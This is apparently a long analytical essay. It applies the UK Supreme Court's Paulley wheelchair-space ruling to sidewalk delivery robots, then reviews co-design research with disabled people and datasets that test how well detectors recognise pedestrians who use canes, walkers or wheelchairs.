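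The court then asks whether the practice puts disabled people at a "substantial disadvantage", meaning one that is more than minor or trivial, compared with people who are not disabled. When someone else has taken the wheelchair space, most passengers can sit or stand elsewhere, but a wheelchair user can't travel. Lord Justice Lewison doubted that first come, first served caused the disadvantage. He attributed it to the design of the bus and to a regulation that stops drivers carrying a wheelchair outside that space. His two colleagues disagreed. Lord Justice Underhill regarded the single space as a background circumstance, and the company's choice about who could use it as the cause.

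If there is a substantial disadvantage, the company must take whatever steps "it is reasonable to have to take" to avoid it. The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body, lists relevant factors in its code of practice. They include whether a step would work, how practicable it is, what it would cost and how much disruption it would cause. Harm to other people counts against a step, even if those people have no special legal protection.

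The duty is also anticipatory, which means a company has to plan for wheelchair users as a group before any particular one arrives. FirstGroup therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying Paulley had turned up unexpectedly. But the court had to consider how a new policy would affect every other passenger who might be in the space. Some of them would have better reasons to stay than having a pushchair that didn't fold.

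### From £5,500 to nothing

Recorder Isaacs, the part-time judge who tried the case in Leeds County Court, found that FirstGroup had discriminated against Paulley and awarded him £5,500. He thought the company could reasonably have required other passengers to vacate the space for a wheelchair user or risk having to leave the bus. He expected little confrontation once everyone knew the rule. In Middlesbrough, another judge found no discrimination in a case against the bus company Arriva with almost identical facts.

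The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed the Leeds decision in December 2014. Lewison imagined a driver having to turn five or six standing passengers off a bus halfway through their journey, or leave a blind passenger somewhere unfamiliar, for a wheelchair user who was in no hurry. Exceptions would solve this problem, but the driver would then have to judge competing claims. He might have to question a mother taking her child to hospital about how ill the child was.

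Lewison also thought the driver couldn't enforce the rule. Regulations allow a driver or the police to remove passengers for smoking or causing a nuisance, but they contain no express duty to leave the wheelchair space. A driver who dragged someone off could be committing battery. Lady Justice Arden agreed that FirstGroup didn't have to compel passengers to move, though she called its duty to wheelchair users "muscular" and thought drivers should try to persuade them. She added that the result might have been different if buggies had always filled the space on Paulley's route.

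In January 2017 all seven Supreme Court judges agreed that FirstGroup should have done more than ask, but they disagreed about how much more.

| | County court | Court of Appeal | Supreme Court majority (4) | Supreme Court minority (3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did FirstGroup break the law? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Did it need a firmer notice? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Must drivers do more than ask? | Yes | Left open | Yes, if the refusal is unreasonable | Yes |
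| Might the other passenger have to leave the bus? | Yes, as the majority read the judgment | No | No | Lord Clarke: sometimes. The others: not by force |
| Damages | £5,500 | None | None | £5,500 |

The judges split over damages because it was unclear whether the woman would have moved if the driver had been firmer. The recorder had made no finding about this, and the majority would not assume that she would have. According to Paulley's own witness statement, she had said that the pushchair didn't fold. The driver recalled her saying that she didn't intend to wake the child. Lord Clarke, in the minority, noted that buggies usually fold and thought she would probably have moved if the driver had told her she must. Paulley therefore received no damages for the delay, although he had established that the policy was unlawful.

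### More than a request, less than ejection

Lord Neuberger gave the main judgment for the majority. He rejected an absolute rule because the person in the space might be frail, might need it for a disability aid, or might be taking infants to an urgent hospital appointment. On a full bus, making room for the wheelchair could force somebody else to get off. He thought that even with exceptions, a policy of ejecting people would lead to confrontation and perhaps violence. Drivers occasionally stopped the bus until a badly behaved passenger complied with the rules, but Paulley's driver testified that a passenger with a kebab was very different from one with a new-born baby.

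But if there was room elsewhere on the bus and the driver thought the refusal unreasonable, Neuberger saw no reason why the driver shouldn't tell the passenger she had to move. If that failed, the driver could consider waiting a few minutes to pressure or shame her into moving. Lord Toulson added that finding out whether there was room was "a matter of looking", and that rules often work because people expect to follow them, even when nobody can enforce them. Lord Sumption agreed with the result but had misgivings, because drivers would be telling passengers they were required to move when, in his view, the law did not require it.

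Lady Hale, who led the minority with Lord Kerr, thought the Court of Appeal was wrong to treat disabled travellers as having the same kind of claim as everyone else. A bus company owes disabled travellers positive duties that it doesn't owe to parents with buggies. She called the argument about enforcement "something of a red herring", because most people do what they are told if the instruction is clear. Kerr thought fewer passengers would refuse to move if they knew the policy required it. He didn't consider it unreasonable for other passengers to put up with some delay so that wheelchair users could travel.

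The minority had the better argument about the notice. FirstGroup had reviewed its communication with customers and concluded that they preferred friendlier signs. As Kerr pointed out, good customer relations were irrelevant unless they helped wheelchair users to board, and he found nothing in the recorder's account to suggest that people were less likely to obey a firm sign. The majority's objection to ejecting passengers is harder to answer, because it is difficult to defend putting a frightened or disabled passenger off at an unfamiliar stop, however strong the next passenger's claim to the space.

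### Need before order of arrival

None of the Supreme Court judges accepted that the woman with the pushchair was entitled to stay because she had arrived first. A wheelchair user has priority partly because he needs the space more, since other passengers can often go somewhere else on the bus and he can't. The law also protects him, because the company must make reasonable adjustments for him but not for a non-disabled parent.

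Need and legal protection don't always favour the same person. A father travelling alone with twins and a pushchair that won't fold may need the space badly, though nobody has a legal duty to make an adjustment for him. Under the majority's approach, he could reasonably refuse to move if there was nowhere else for him to go. So when neither passenger has an alternative on that bus, whoever got there first keeps the space. The same applies when the person in the space is another wheelchair user.

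Other disabled people may need the space too. Hale cited figures of 12 million disabled people in the UK, of whom only about 1.2 million used wheelchairs. According to Disability News Service, the transport department later recognised that people with walking aids, parents with disabled children and owners of assistance dogs could have legitimate claims to the space. If a man with a walking frame is already there when a wheelchair user wants to board, a driver can't decide between them using a rule that puts disabled people first.

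Transport for London, which runs the capital's bus network, changed its instructions quickly. Its *Important message after the ruling by the Supreme Court* (2017) told drivers that asking once was not enough. If several attempts failed, they had to tell their controller what they had done and make sure the next driver knew that a wheelchair user was waiting.

Changing the law has taken longer. In March 2018 the government accepted in principle a recommendation to let drivers remove passengers who unreasonably refused to move (Ghani, *Response to advice on the use of wheelchair spaces onboard buses*). Three years later the transport department was still promising to consult on new regulations (Local Transport Today, *Protection for wheelchair spaces*, 2021). According to the government's guidance, *Buses and coaches* (2024), drivers have no legal power to move such passengers but should tell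 them that they are required to move. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, has since begun a review of the law on accessible transport and expects to report in February 2029.

### If a robot had been in the space

None of the judges discussed robots, and no court appears to have applied the case to one, so any comparison is an argument by analogy. Suppose Paulley meets a delivery robot on a path too narrow for both, and the robot got there first.

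Ordering a robot to back up doesn't wrong it, because it has no needs of its own. It has no child to wake or hospital appointment to keep, and it can't be frightened by an unfamiliar street. Most of Neuberger's objections to an absolute rule therefore don't apply. The Court of Appeal's approach would still take the customer's interest into account, but that interest is usually smaller than a bus passenger's, because she is waiting indoors and her lunch will arrive only a minute late.

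A customer waiting for urgent medicine has a stronger claim, especially if she is disabled herself. But the operator can get the medicine to her in time without making Paulley give way, by sending the robot earlier, choosing a wider route or using a human courier. Nobody could make such arrangements for the woman with the pushchair, and Paulley could only wait for the next bus.

An operator can also enforce a rule on its robot by changing the software, whereas FirstGroup's driver could only try to persuade his passenger or shame them in front of the others. Sumption's worry about announcing a requirement that doesn't exist would no longer apply either, since the operator could program the robot to give way as promised. Purchase (2017), in *Case Comment*, argues that the ruling matters beyond buses because it bears on how far a company must influence people who have no duties to disabled people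 themselves. An operator has less excuse than FirstGroup because it controls the robot that is in the way.

The majority rejected a strict rule for passengers mainly because it could be unfair to the person in the space and because drivers would struggle to enforce it. Neither reason matters much when a robot is in the way. Even the more cautious of the two Supreme Court positions therefore seems to support a hard constraint that robots must yield. But an operator's control over its software doesn't guarantee that a robot will yield, as Mark Chaney's collision in West Hollywood showed.

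Underhill's reasoning about the cause of the disadvantage is useful here too. Where an operator's robots wait is its own practice, and the width of the path is a background circumstance that it knew about when it chose the route, though it might blame the narrow path much as Lewison blamed the design of the bus. It might also be easier to prove that a different rule would have helped than it was on the bus, where nobody could establish what the woman would have done if the driver had been firmer. Engineers could replay a robot's recorded data with a different rule and see whether it would have moved, but only if the operator had kept the data and a court could obtain it.

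### Where the comparison breaks down

Paulley wanted to use FirstGroup's service, and the part of the Equality Act he relied on protects people who require a service. A pedestrian trying to get past a delivery robot doesn't require a service from its operator. The San Diego plaintiffs faced a similar problem under American law when they sued the scooter companies. A British pedestrian might have a better claim against a public authority that had authorised the robots, because public authorities also have to make reasonable adjustments when they carry out their functions. One of the main precedents in Paulley's case, *Finnigan*, was a claim against a police force. But this route, too, seems untested for robots.

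The bus also had a marked space. Regulations set its dimensions, require a wheelchair sign beside it and define when it counts as occupied. Most of a sidewalk has no such markings, and no group has a special claim to any part of it. A curb ramp is the closest equivalent, because its purpose is obvious and someone on wheels may have no other way through. Elsewhere, an instruction to give wheelchair users priority doesn't settle questions such as how much room the robot should leave and how early it should move.

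Most encounters with robots are also much shorter than Paulley's wait. The recorder thought being delayed at all, when other passengers could travel, was a substantial disadvantage. Lewison was unsure, and thought it might depend on how often the buses ran. If a robot holds someone up for five seconds on a quiet path, a court might well call the disadvantage trivial. It would be harder for a court to call the same delay trivial if the person was still in the road, as Emily Ackerman was.

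The majority's solution depends heavily on the driver's judgment. He can ask why the woman won't move, listen to her answer, look for an empty seat and try again. Toulson was probably right that this isn't difficult for a bus driver. It is much harder for a robot, which may not recognise a wheelchair and can't see that a man walking without a stick has poor balance. An operator can avoid part of this problem by making its robots yield to everybody, so that nobody has to look disabled to get past. However, this makes deliveries slower, and robots get stuck in crowds.

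Yielding to everybody doesn't work when two people need opposite things. A robot might have a wheelchair user approaching from one side and a blind woman with a guide dog from the other, and room to back up in only one direction. A sensible start would be to ask who could more easily go another way, as the bus driver should. But the wheelchair user may know of a driveway that the robot can't see, and the blind woman may not know the robot is there. A remote supervisor could speak to both of them, if one was watching and the robot had stopped in time.

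## Carnegie Mellon: disabled people and engineers design robots together

An operator can ask wheelchair users and blind people what they need while engineers are still deciding how its robot will behave. In co-design, the people a product will affect develop it with engineers instead of commenting on it once it is finished. Han and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, tried this for sidewalk robots a few years after the incident on Forbes Avenue. They interviewed 15 people with mobility disabilities and then eight people who build or study robots. They then ran four 90-minute workshops, each with one disabled person and one roboticist. They held all the interviews and workshops by video call.

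### What wheelchair users expected

Twelve of the 15 used wheelchairs, one used two canes, and two had difficulty walking. The researchers showed them a video of a delivery robot and asked about its size, speed, signals and other features. All 15 worried about competing with robots for space. Ten described what they would do if a robot didn't make way. Five would back up and leave the sidewalk, three would try the grass or uneven ground, two would change their route, and one would shelter beside a house or shop. One man mentioned both leaving the sidewalk and using the grass, but warned that his power wheelchair could sink in after rain. Someone who leaves the sidewalk may also struggle to get back onto it.

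The researchers also showed a photo of several robots on a sidewalk, and 14 of the 15 participants reacted badly. Two said they would hesitate to go through the gap between the robots because they found it hard to judge whether it was wide enough and couldn't predict what the robots would do next. Nine doubted that robots could navigate around mobility aids, which don't move the way walking people do.

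Even so, 80% of them (12 people) were interested in using delivery robots. They thought delivery alone would do too little for disabled people and were keener on robots that cleared snow or reported potholes.

### A polite robot in the wrong place

The participants disagreed about almost every feature, and often saw drawbacks in the options they liked.

| Feature | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
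| Large robot | Tall enough to touch, with room for controls on top | Blocks the path and frightens people |
| Small robot | Takes up less space and is less frightening | A wheelchair user may not notice it from a distance |
| Robot stops for people | Lets them go first | May stop where a wheelchair needs to go |
| Spoken commands | Nobody has to pause what they are doing | The robot may misunderstand accents |
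| Text and icons | Work when a crowd drowns out sound | Hard to read low down; an arrow doesn't show who should move |

Three participants pointed out that a robot that stops to let them pass might block their wheelchair's path. They would then have to steer around it, which takes time and effort in a manual wheelchair.

Wheelchair users may also need room to turn round. US accessibility standards for buildings generally require 36 inches (91 cm) of clear width for a wheelchair going straight and a circle 60 inches (152 cm) across for turning. If a Starship robot 57 cm wide stops at the edge of a path 180 cm wide, it leaves 123 cm, which is enough for a wheelchair user to get past but not to turn round next to it.

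A tester ran into this problem in a virtual-reality version of the Forbes Avenue encounter. *Integrating Urban Accessibility into Human-Robot Interaction Evaluation* (Han, Fox and Martelaro, 2024) reports that the robot kept an acceptable distance but stopped where the wheelchair had no room to make its wide turn. The tester was an able-bodied man steering a simulated wheelchair with joysticks, so his experience shows a problem with the geometry but not how a wheelchair user would cope with it. The researchers argue that tests of "smooth navigation" miss such problems, and propose measuring "accessible navigation" as well. They also showed videos to two wheelchair users, one of whom said she couldn't adjust in time to a robot travelling at 10 miles per hour, which is below Pennsylvania's sidewalk limit of 12.

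### Why companies put accessibility off

Han and colleagues interviewed eight practitioners, four in industry and four in universities. An engineer at a large company said that it always chose "high impact, low effort tasks first", and that accessibility gets lower priority when impact means the number of people affected.

Suppose a company scores each feature by dividing the number of people it helps by the weeks of work it needs. In an invented example, a quicker checkout that helps 20,000 customers and takes two weeks scores 10,000. A feature that moves a robot off a ramp when a wheelchair approaches helps 100 people and takes four weeks, so it scores 25. Each wheelchair user would have to count 400 times as much as a customer for the two features to tie, or 800 times as much if the number of customers doubled. As a company grows, this method pushes non-users with rare needs further down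 the list, even if nobody at the company wants to neglect them.

A product manager at a start-up said the main reason was money. He said many start-ups either don't know about accessibility requirements or decide that if they followed them, "they would run out of money before they could make their first robot". The engineer said companies tend to act only after a problem occurs, and a safety engineer said the companies then hope to persuade regulators not to shut them down.

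Lack of money is a better excuse for a company building its first robot than for one with hundreds on the street. Putting off improvements can also cost more. A design manager tried to improve an interface late in development but ran into complicated hardware, basic software and parts that didn't work together. The product manager recalled that designing for older people had made a robot communicate better with everyone, and that this became a competitive advantage.

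Five of the eight wanted more regulation or clearer guidelines. A company that spends heavily on accessibility may lose out to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds both removes that problem. One researcher suggested that robots should have to replan their route when they detect someone approaching a curb ramp, and that cities should limit how many robots can use a road at once.

None of the eight is listed as working for a sidewalk delivery company, so this is evidence about robotics in general. In *What we Learn on the Streets*, Dobrosovestnova and Weiss (2024) interviewed a company that deploys delivery robots in public, and called one of their themes "People not Users". So at least some people in the industry know that their robots affect people other than their customers.

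### Four robots on paper

In the workshops, Han and colleagues asked each pair to reimagine sidewalk robots with accessibility as the priority. No pair chose a delivery robot. Will, a lawyer who uses a power wheelchair, and Emma, an engineer, designed a snow plough that would work when few people were about and could pull out a wheelchair stuck in the snow. Zac, who also uses a power wheelchair, and Nora, a researcher, designed a guide that would accompany people across the road and signal cars to stop.

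Adrianne, a power wheelchair user with limited use of her hands, wanted a robot to fetch groceries. With a human helper, she could collect five items in about 20 minutes. Her partner Michael, who runs a robotics start-up, admitted that a robot wouldn't be as fast. She said it would be fine for it to take three times as long, because she didn't like inconveniencing people by asking for help. If Michael had designed the robot alone, he might have focused on speed rather than the independence Adrianne wanted.

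The fourth pair disagreed about how the robot might affect other people on the sidewalk. Lily, who walks with canes, wanted a robot that would carry her belongings and adjust its height, because bending or stretching could throw her off balance. Bella, a researcher, worried that a shape-changing robot might terrify older people. Lily accepted that it could disturb some people but argued that it would also help wheelchair users, and the adjustable height stayed in the design.

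The disabled person was speaking as a user, while the researcher was guessing what older non-users would think. No older person was there to say whether Bella was right. Co-design gives more influence to the people who take part, so a company can't assume that one disabled participant represents everyone who will encounter its robot.

Lily and Bella did add two features for non-users. The robot would park itself out of the way when it couldn't follow its user, and other people would have limited controls to move it if they found it unattended. Similar controls on a delivery robot might have let someone like Emily Ackerman clear the ramp herself, if she could operate them from the road.

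### Blind people who had met the robots

Han and colleagues acknowledge that people with visual impairments may need different things from a robot. For *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me*, Bhat and Zhao (2022) interviewed 17 legally blind people aged 24 to 79 about vacuum robots, drones and delivery robots. Six of the participants had encountered delivery robots on sidewalks, three frequently.

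One was Thomas, the 79-year-old whose words gave the paper its title. He was walking in San Francisco when he heard something between bursts of traffic noise, and then his cane touched a moving box, which seemed to stop. He felt it with his hand and guessed that it was delivering something. He worried that he would trip over a moving robot if his cane missed it. Ara, who has low vision, had walked into a robot with the sun in her face. She was less afraid of injury than of a robot breaking her cane, which she called "a bigger problem".

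Others worried about their guide dogs. Rose had heard of dogs and robots getting stuck because neither would move over. Starship's *Accessibility and Robot Delivery* (2026) says that in tests with the charity Guide Dogs UK, the dogs treated robots like any other street furniture. This suggests that the dogs are unlikely to panic, but Haben Girma felt her own dog tense in front of a Starship robot. Unlike street furniture, a robot may also start moving as the dog goes round it.

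Bhat and Zhao's participants considered delivery robots fairly safe, rating them 5.4 on average on a scale from 1 (completely unsafe) to 7 (completely safe), compared with 4.4 for drones. A cane user who writes the blog Veronica With Four Eyes says no robot on her campus has blocked her way for more than a minute or two. If one is standing on a kerb ramp, she waits or uses her cane to step onto the kerb, which someone in a wheelchair can't do.

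All 17 people wanted robots to make a distinctive sound. But one of them, John, is so sensitive to sound that he can't stay in the house while his vacuum robot runs. Deaf pedestrians wouldn't hear the signal, and some of the wheelchair users in Pittsburgh said it can be hard to tell where a sound is coming from on a crowded sidewalk. Using light as well as sound would reach more people. Making the robots louder could make it harder for blind people to hear the traffic noise they rely on.

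### Small groups and imagined robots

Fifteen people are too few to estimate how many wheelchair users hold a particular opinion, especially since the researchers did not choose them at random. A small group is better for discovering problems. If a problem affects one wheelchair user in ten, the chance that at least one of 15 randomly chosen people has it is

1 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.79

If a problem affects one in fifty people, a company that interviews 15 has about a 26% chance of speaking to someone affected. The company will therefore probably hear about common problems but miss many rare ones, including some that are dangerous.

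The Pittsburgh group was also young, with an average age of 32.5 and a maximum of 52. Nobody was listed as using a mobility scooter. Older people may react more slowly, tire sooner or have poor sight as well as difficulty walking, so adding more people in their thirties wouldn't represent them.

Two of the practitioners warned that people may also misjudge what they would do around a robot they have seen only on video. Han and colleagues' participants liked the idea of speaking to robots, but some earlier studies suggest that people rarely start such conversations. Both findings could be right, because a wheelchair user trapped in the road has more reason to speak to a robot than a shopper passing one in a mall. Finding out would require testing the robots with disabled people on a real sidewalk.

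*Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) lists recruitment and transport among the reasons researchers rarely include people with severe motor disabilities. It also cites evidence that disabled and non-disabled people experience the same controls differently, so non-disabled volunteers are poor substitutes.

More recent studies have included a wider range of disabled people, but mostly as users. *Robot-Assisted Group Tours for Blind People* (2026) interviewed five blind people and five museum experts, built a robot that helps blind visitors join a tour, and tested it with eight blind people. *CMU Study Shows How Blind People Share Control With Robots* (Lindahl, 2026) describes another museum study, in which blind visitors switched between following a robotic guide and making their own decisions. *Designing Social Robots for Social-Cognition Training with Autistic Adults*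 (2026) held one 90-minute online session with five autistic men, and its team included an autistic researcher.

These people could put up with some awkwardness because the robot was there to help them. A pedestrian gets no such help, so she may be less patient with the same robot. *I have a package for Mr and Mrs Smith* considers bystanders. In six workshops, 22 people helped design a ground robot and a drone for healthcare deliveries, and the researchers then tested prototypes with 24 people in a laboratory. Familiar colours and icons helped bystanders recognise what the vehicles were for, but a blind pedestrian would need that information in another form. *Exploring Participatory Design for Delivery Robots to Prevent and Address Impediment* (Song, Fan and colleagues, 2025) also takes the bystander's perspective. There seems to be no comparable work on sidewalk robots with Deaf people or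 people with learning disabilities.

### Improving a robot or refusing it

Han and colleagues asked people how they wanted companies to introduce sidewalk robots, which left little room to say that companies shouldn't introduce them at all. Critics of participation often make this complaint. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that most projects consult people about details without giving them power over the main decisions. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) argues that such projects take the technology for granted, and that companies benefit from appearing to involve the public.

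The Carnegie Mellon workshops don't entirely fit that description. The four pairs could choose what their robot was for, and none chose delivery. But they weren't designing for a company that planned to build the robots, so nobody had to act on their choices. Han, Fox and Martelaro say that workshops like these often struggle to get from ideas to implementation.

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) calls the abuse of participation "participation-washing" and argues that researchers and companies should recognise taking part in design as work. Han and colleagues gave each participant a $20 gift card per session, or about $13 an hour for a workshop. The five autistic adults received nothing. By contrast, most of a company's engineers earn a salary for the time they spend listening to participants.

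Token participation can also help a company sell its robots. The engineer who explained how her company set priorities said showing disabled people's reactions could help win approval from public bodies. Han and colleagues warn that companies may use accessibility features to justify deploying robots that some disabled people don't want on the sidewalk.

Defenders reply that participation done badly is a reason to do it better. *Power to the People?* (2022) accepts that participation has limits, but argues that it can increase a community's knowledge and power if engagement is continuous. Most of the commercial AI lab staff interviewed for *Going public* (2023) also felt responsible for avoiding token participation, though some described a conflict with their employer's business needs.

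Starship's record partly supports the defenders. After talking to sight loss charities, the company replaced its robots' pale yellow flags with bright orange ones with built-in lights. It says that when a robot meets a wheelchair on a narrow path, a human operator now takes over and the robot reverses out of the way. It also says its robots now wait away from the push button at crossings. These changes help pedestrians, whatever the company's motives.

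Starship also has an Accessibility Advisory Panel, with members from the Royal National Institute of Blind People, the University of Leeds and the charity Leonard Cheshire. In the BBC's *Making AI delivery robots disability-friendly and 'cautious pedestrians'*, panel member Steve Tyler of Leonard Cheshire, who is blind, said he saw many opportunities and many threats in the technology. But in April 2026, a week after launching in Sheffield, Starship said its robots could not yet recognise white canes well enough to announce themselves to cane users. Nothing suggests that the panel had asked for a delay, and Starship doesn't say that the panel could have imposed one.

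### Making the advice binding

*The Right to AI* (2025) argues that participation needs a way to turn discussion into influence. For a delivery company, the simplest would be a written list of conditions that the robots must meet before they start in a new area. Disabled people would help write the list and test the robots. Bhat and Zhao also recommend that disabled people test robots before deployment. In Sheffield, such a condition might have required robots to recognise canes or, until they could, to announce themselves to everyone they approached.

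The company would also have to stop ranking these conditions against ordinary features. Otherwise, it will usually put a quicker checkout ahead of making the robot move off a ramp. Engineers would need to repeat the tests after each major software update, because a change that speeds up deliveries could bring back an old problem.

Companies also need a way to accept ideas from outside. Tim, a blind man Bhat and Zhao interviewed, called the maker of his robot vacuum to suggest a couple of easy fixes for features he couldn't use. He said the company refused to listen and claimed he might sue if it used his ideas. A short agreement letting the company use a suggestion would presumably solve this. A company could also promise to answer every recommendation from its panel in public and explain any refusal.

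A company can drop any of these promises when money is short, so a city would have to write them into the permit. The permit could let the panel suspend robots on a route where they keep blocking ramps, until the operator shows that it has fixed the problem. Disabled people's organisations should choose the panel's members, because a panel appointed by a company may come to agree with it. The operator should pay the members through the city.

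The strongest objection is that a few people would then have power over a service that many others want, including other disabled people. Starship says that a quarter of its regular UK customers are disabled or live with someone who is. This is a good reason to limit the panel's veto to serious hazards such as blocked ramps and crossings, and to let the city decide whether to allow robots at all. It would also be unwise to give the panel the final say on questions such as robot size, because disabled people disagree about them and the answer would depend on who was on the panel. For those questions, the permit could require the company to test the options with wheelchair users, blind people and other affected groups, and publish the results for each group separately.

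## Two datasets: whether machines recognise disabled pedestrians

A permit can require robots to give way to wheelchair users, but a robot first has to recognise that a person is in front of it. Jutta Treviranus, who directs the Inclusive Design Research Centre at OCAD University in Toronto, tested a system for self-driving cars with footage of a friend who moves backwards in her wheelchair, pushing with her feet. *Addressing Disability and Ableist Bias in Autonomous Vehicles* (Moura, 2022) reports that the system failed to recognise the friend as a person and indicated that the car should continue through the intersection, where it would have hit her. When Treviranus raised the problem, she was told that the model would improve with more images of people in wheelchairs.

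Other accounts differ in detail. The American Foundation for the Blind describes a simulated car that "consistently collided" with the friend, while Moura describes one system's response and calls the evidence anecdotal. Both cite Treviranus's writing from 2018. A year earlier, in *Start your machine learning engines and race to the edge!* (Treviranus, 2017), she described a friend called Adam, who has cerebral palsy and also travels backwards. He looks over his shoulder and goes faster than most pedestrians, and his path can seem erratic. At intersections, well-meaning strangers sometimes grab his wheelchair, turn it round and push him back onto the sidewalk. Treviranus feared that machines would misunderstand him too, because developers often "clean" their data by removing unusual cases.

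The 2017 article is a warning and reports no test. *Considerations for AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (Trewin, Basson and colleagues, 2019), which Treviranus co-wrote, mentions a similar friend, also without a test. The example shows how a system could fail, but not how often systems do. More general claims can also rest on little evidence. In *In the blind spot of AI-based mobility*, Ibrahimi, Masso and colleagues (2026) write that self-driving systems often struggle to recognise wheelchair users, but they cite a report by the AI Now Institute (2019) and did not test any systems. They tested people instead, and the 1,272 participants in their eye-tracking experiment tended to overlook people with reduced mobility.

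### Nine kinds of pedestrian

Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, measured how well software can distinguish pedestrians with different mobility aids. They put a camera on a four-metre pole in a car park at Polytechnique Montréal and filmed volunteers for a total of 35 minutes on one day. The volunteers shared three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes. The dataset has more than 28,000 images and sorts people into nine categories, including cane users, people resting with a walker and people pushing an empty wheelchair.

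The team used it to test seven detectors. A detector draws a box round each object it finds in an image, labels the object, and gives the label a confidence score. All seven had already been trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and the team trained them further on its own images.

Liu and colleagues scored the detectors by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100. A box counts as correct if it has the right label and overlaps enough with the box that a human annotator drew. Suppose there are four cane users, and a detector labels five boxes "cane user". In order of confidence, the labels are right, wrong, right, wrong and wrong. When the detector finds its first cane user, all its boxes so far are correct, so its precision is 1. When it finds the second, two of its three boxes are correct, so its precision is 0.67. It never finds the other two, and each of them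 counts as zero:

(1 + 0.67 + 0 + 0) / 4 ≈ 0.42, or a score of 42

A detector therefore loses points both for missing cane users and for confidently giving other people the wrong label. The published scores also average over looser and stricter rules about how closely the boxes must overlap. These are the results for two of the detectors in seven of the nine categories:

| Pedestrian | YOLOX | Faster R-CNN |
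|---|---|---|
| Two people, one pushing the other in a wheelchair | 74.4 | 74.0 |
| Alone in a wheelchair | 72.2 | 62.2 |
| Resting with a walker | 53.9 | 48.6 |
| No mobility aid | 44.1 | 36.5 |
| Walking with a walker | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Pushing an empty wheelchair | 27.3 | 44.2 |
| Using a cane | 8.8 | 8.7 |
| Average of all nine categories | 49.5 | 49.4 |

YOLOX did much better with lone wheelchair users than with people who had no mobility aid, so wheelchairs are not inherently hard for software to recognise. But none of the seven detectors scored above 14.0 for cane users. Under more lenient scoring, which accepts a 50% overlap, YOLOX still scores only 16.2 for cane users, compared with 88.9 for lone wheelchair users.

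A company that compared only the averages would think YOLOX and Faster R-CNN equally good, although YOLOX scores almost 18 points lower for people walking with a walker. Even if YOLOX had recognised no cane users, its average would have dropped by only about one point. This is the argument for subgroup evaluation, which means reporting test results separately for each affected group. The average here counts all nine categories equally, and cane users would affect it even less if a company weighted the categories by how often each kind of person appears on the street.

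### A cane user labelled as an ordinary pedestrian

Liu and colleagues found that the detectors often mistook cane users for pedestrians without an aid, probably because a cane is so thin, so a score of 8.8 doesn't mean that YOLOX overlooked nine cane users out of ten. Counts from one of the test videos fit this finding. The annotators marked 17,383 pedestrians without an aid, counting each person again in every frame, but YOLOX combined with a tracking program reported 30,304. Some of the extra ones may be duplicates, but many were probably cane users.

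Mistaking a cane user for an ordinary pedestrian is usually less dangerous than missing them altogether, because the robot can still keep its distance. But the mistake matters if the robot relies on ordinary pedestrians to see it and step aside, or makes a sound only when it recognises a cane. With Treviranus's friend, the system reportedly made the worse error of not detecting a person at all. Average precision combines both errors in one number, so a city assessing a robot's safety should ask separately how often it misses people with canes and how often it mislabels them.

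People are also harder to recognise when something is in the way. YOLOX's overall score was 56.0 for people in full view and 13.4 for those partly hidden. A delivery robot's camera is usually far lower than four metres, so on a busy sidewalk other people's legs will often block its view. But a cane right in front of the robot would look much bigger than one filmed from a pole. We can't tell from the Montréal scores which effect matters more.

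### Students with borrowed canes

The people in the videos were graduate students who don't need mobility aids. They acted out scenarios and swapped aids during each session. This was convenient, and it meant no disabled person had to appear in a public dataset. But a student may just carry a cane, while someone who needs it may lean on it, stoop or take shorter steps. Real cane users might be easier to recognise than the students, in which case 8.8 is too pessimistic.

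In other ways the test was too easy. The detectors were trained and tested on the same few aids, in the same car park, on the same day. A power wheelchair with a headrest and a bag on the back may look quite different from the three in Montréal, and none of the nine categories is for mobility scooters like Mark Chaney's. The score of 72.2 for lone wheelchair users would probably be lower on a real street, and it is little guide to how well the detectors would recognise someone who moves the way Adam does. Moura argues that developers shouldn't use synthetic data instead of including disabled people. Actors are more realistic than computer-generated figures, but the same objection applies to using them.

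Developers don't have many alternatives. Well-known driving datasets such as KITTI and Cityscapes label people as pedestrians without recording whether they use a mobility aid. Liu and colleagues list a dataset of about 17,000 images from a hospital, a simulated one called X-World that includes wheelchairs and canes, and one of about 2,800 images that isn't public. They knew of no public dataset that showed people with a variety of aids outdoors, but *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (Ni, Kühnel and Jiang, 2025) had already described one. It has 11,196 thermal images taken at an intersection in all four seasons, with separate labels for wheelchairs, rollators, crutches, walking sticks and white canes. People with these aids appear much less often than people without them, and Ni and colleagues warn that detectors may learn to recognise the rarer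 groups poorly.

### Eleven blind people on eight routes

A robot that labels a pedestrian correctly still has to predict where that person will go next. *Text to Blind Motion* (Kim, Sengupta and colleagues, 2024) introduces BlindWays, a dataset of how blind people move through a city. Ten blind people and one with low vision walked eight routes with their own canes or guide dogs, following spoken directions from Google Maps. Blind advisers and mobility instructors helped plan the routes, which included staircases, open spaces, parked bicycles and a road with a rail track in the middle. Participants wore motion sensors, with another on the cane or guide dog. They earned $50 an hour, and two researchers followed them for safety. The dataset contains about 2.8 hours of movement in 1,029 clips, each with two written descriptions.

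The researchers used two existing models, HumanML3D and MotionGPT, to generate movement from these descriptions. They compared versions trained on BlindWays, on Motion-X (a general collection of 144 hours of human movement), or on Motion-X and then BlindWays. Lower numbers are better throughout the table, and HumanML3D's result comes first in each cell.

| Training data | Distance from real blind people's movement | Position error, whole body | Position error, cane or guide dog |
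|---|---|---|---|
| Motion-X | 11.2 / 15.0 | 3.23 / 3.51 | 0.50 / 0.54 |
| BlindWays | 3.3 / 5.1 | 3.36 / 3.41 | 0.41 / 0.40 |
| Motion-X, then BlindWays | 8.6 / 10.3 | 3.43 / 3.50 | 0.62 / 0.60 |

The left-hand scores compare the generated clips as a group with real ones, and real recordings score about 0.26. Training on blind people's movement made the clips far more realistic and the position of the cane or dog more accurate. But it hardly changed the whole-body error, and the HumanML3D results got slightly worse.

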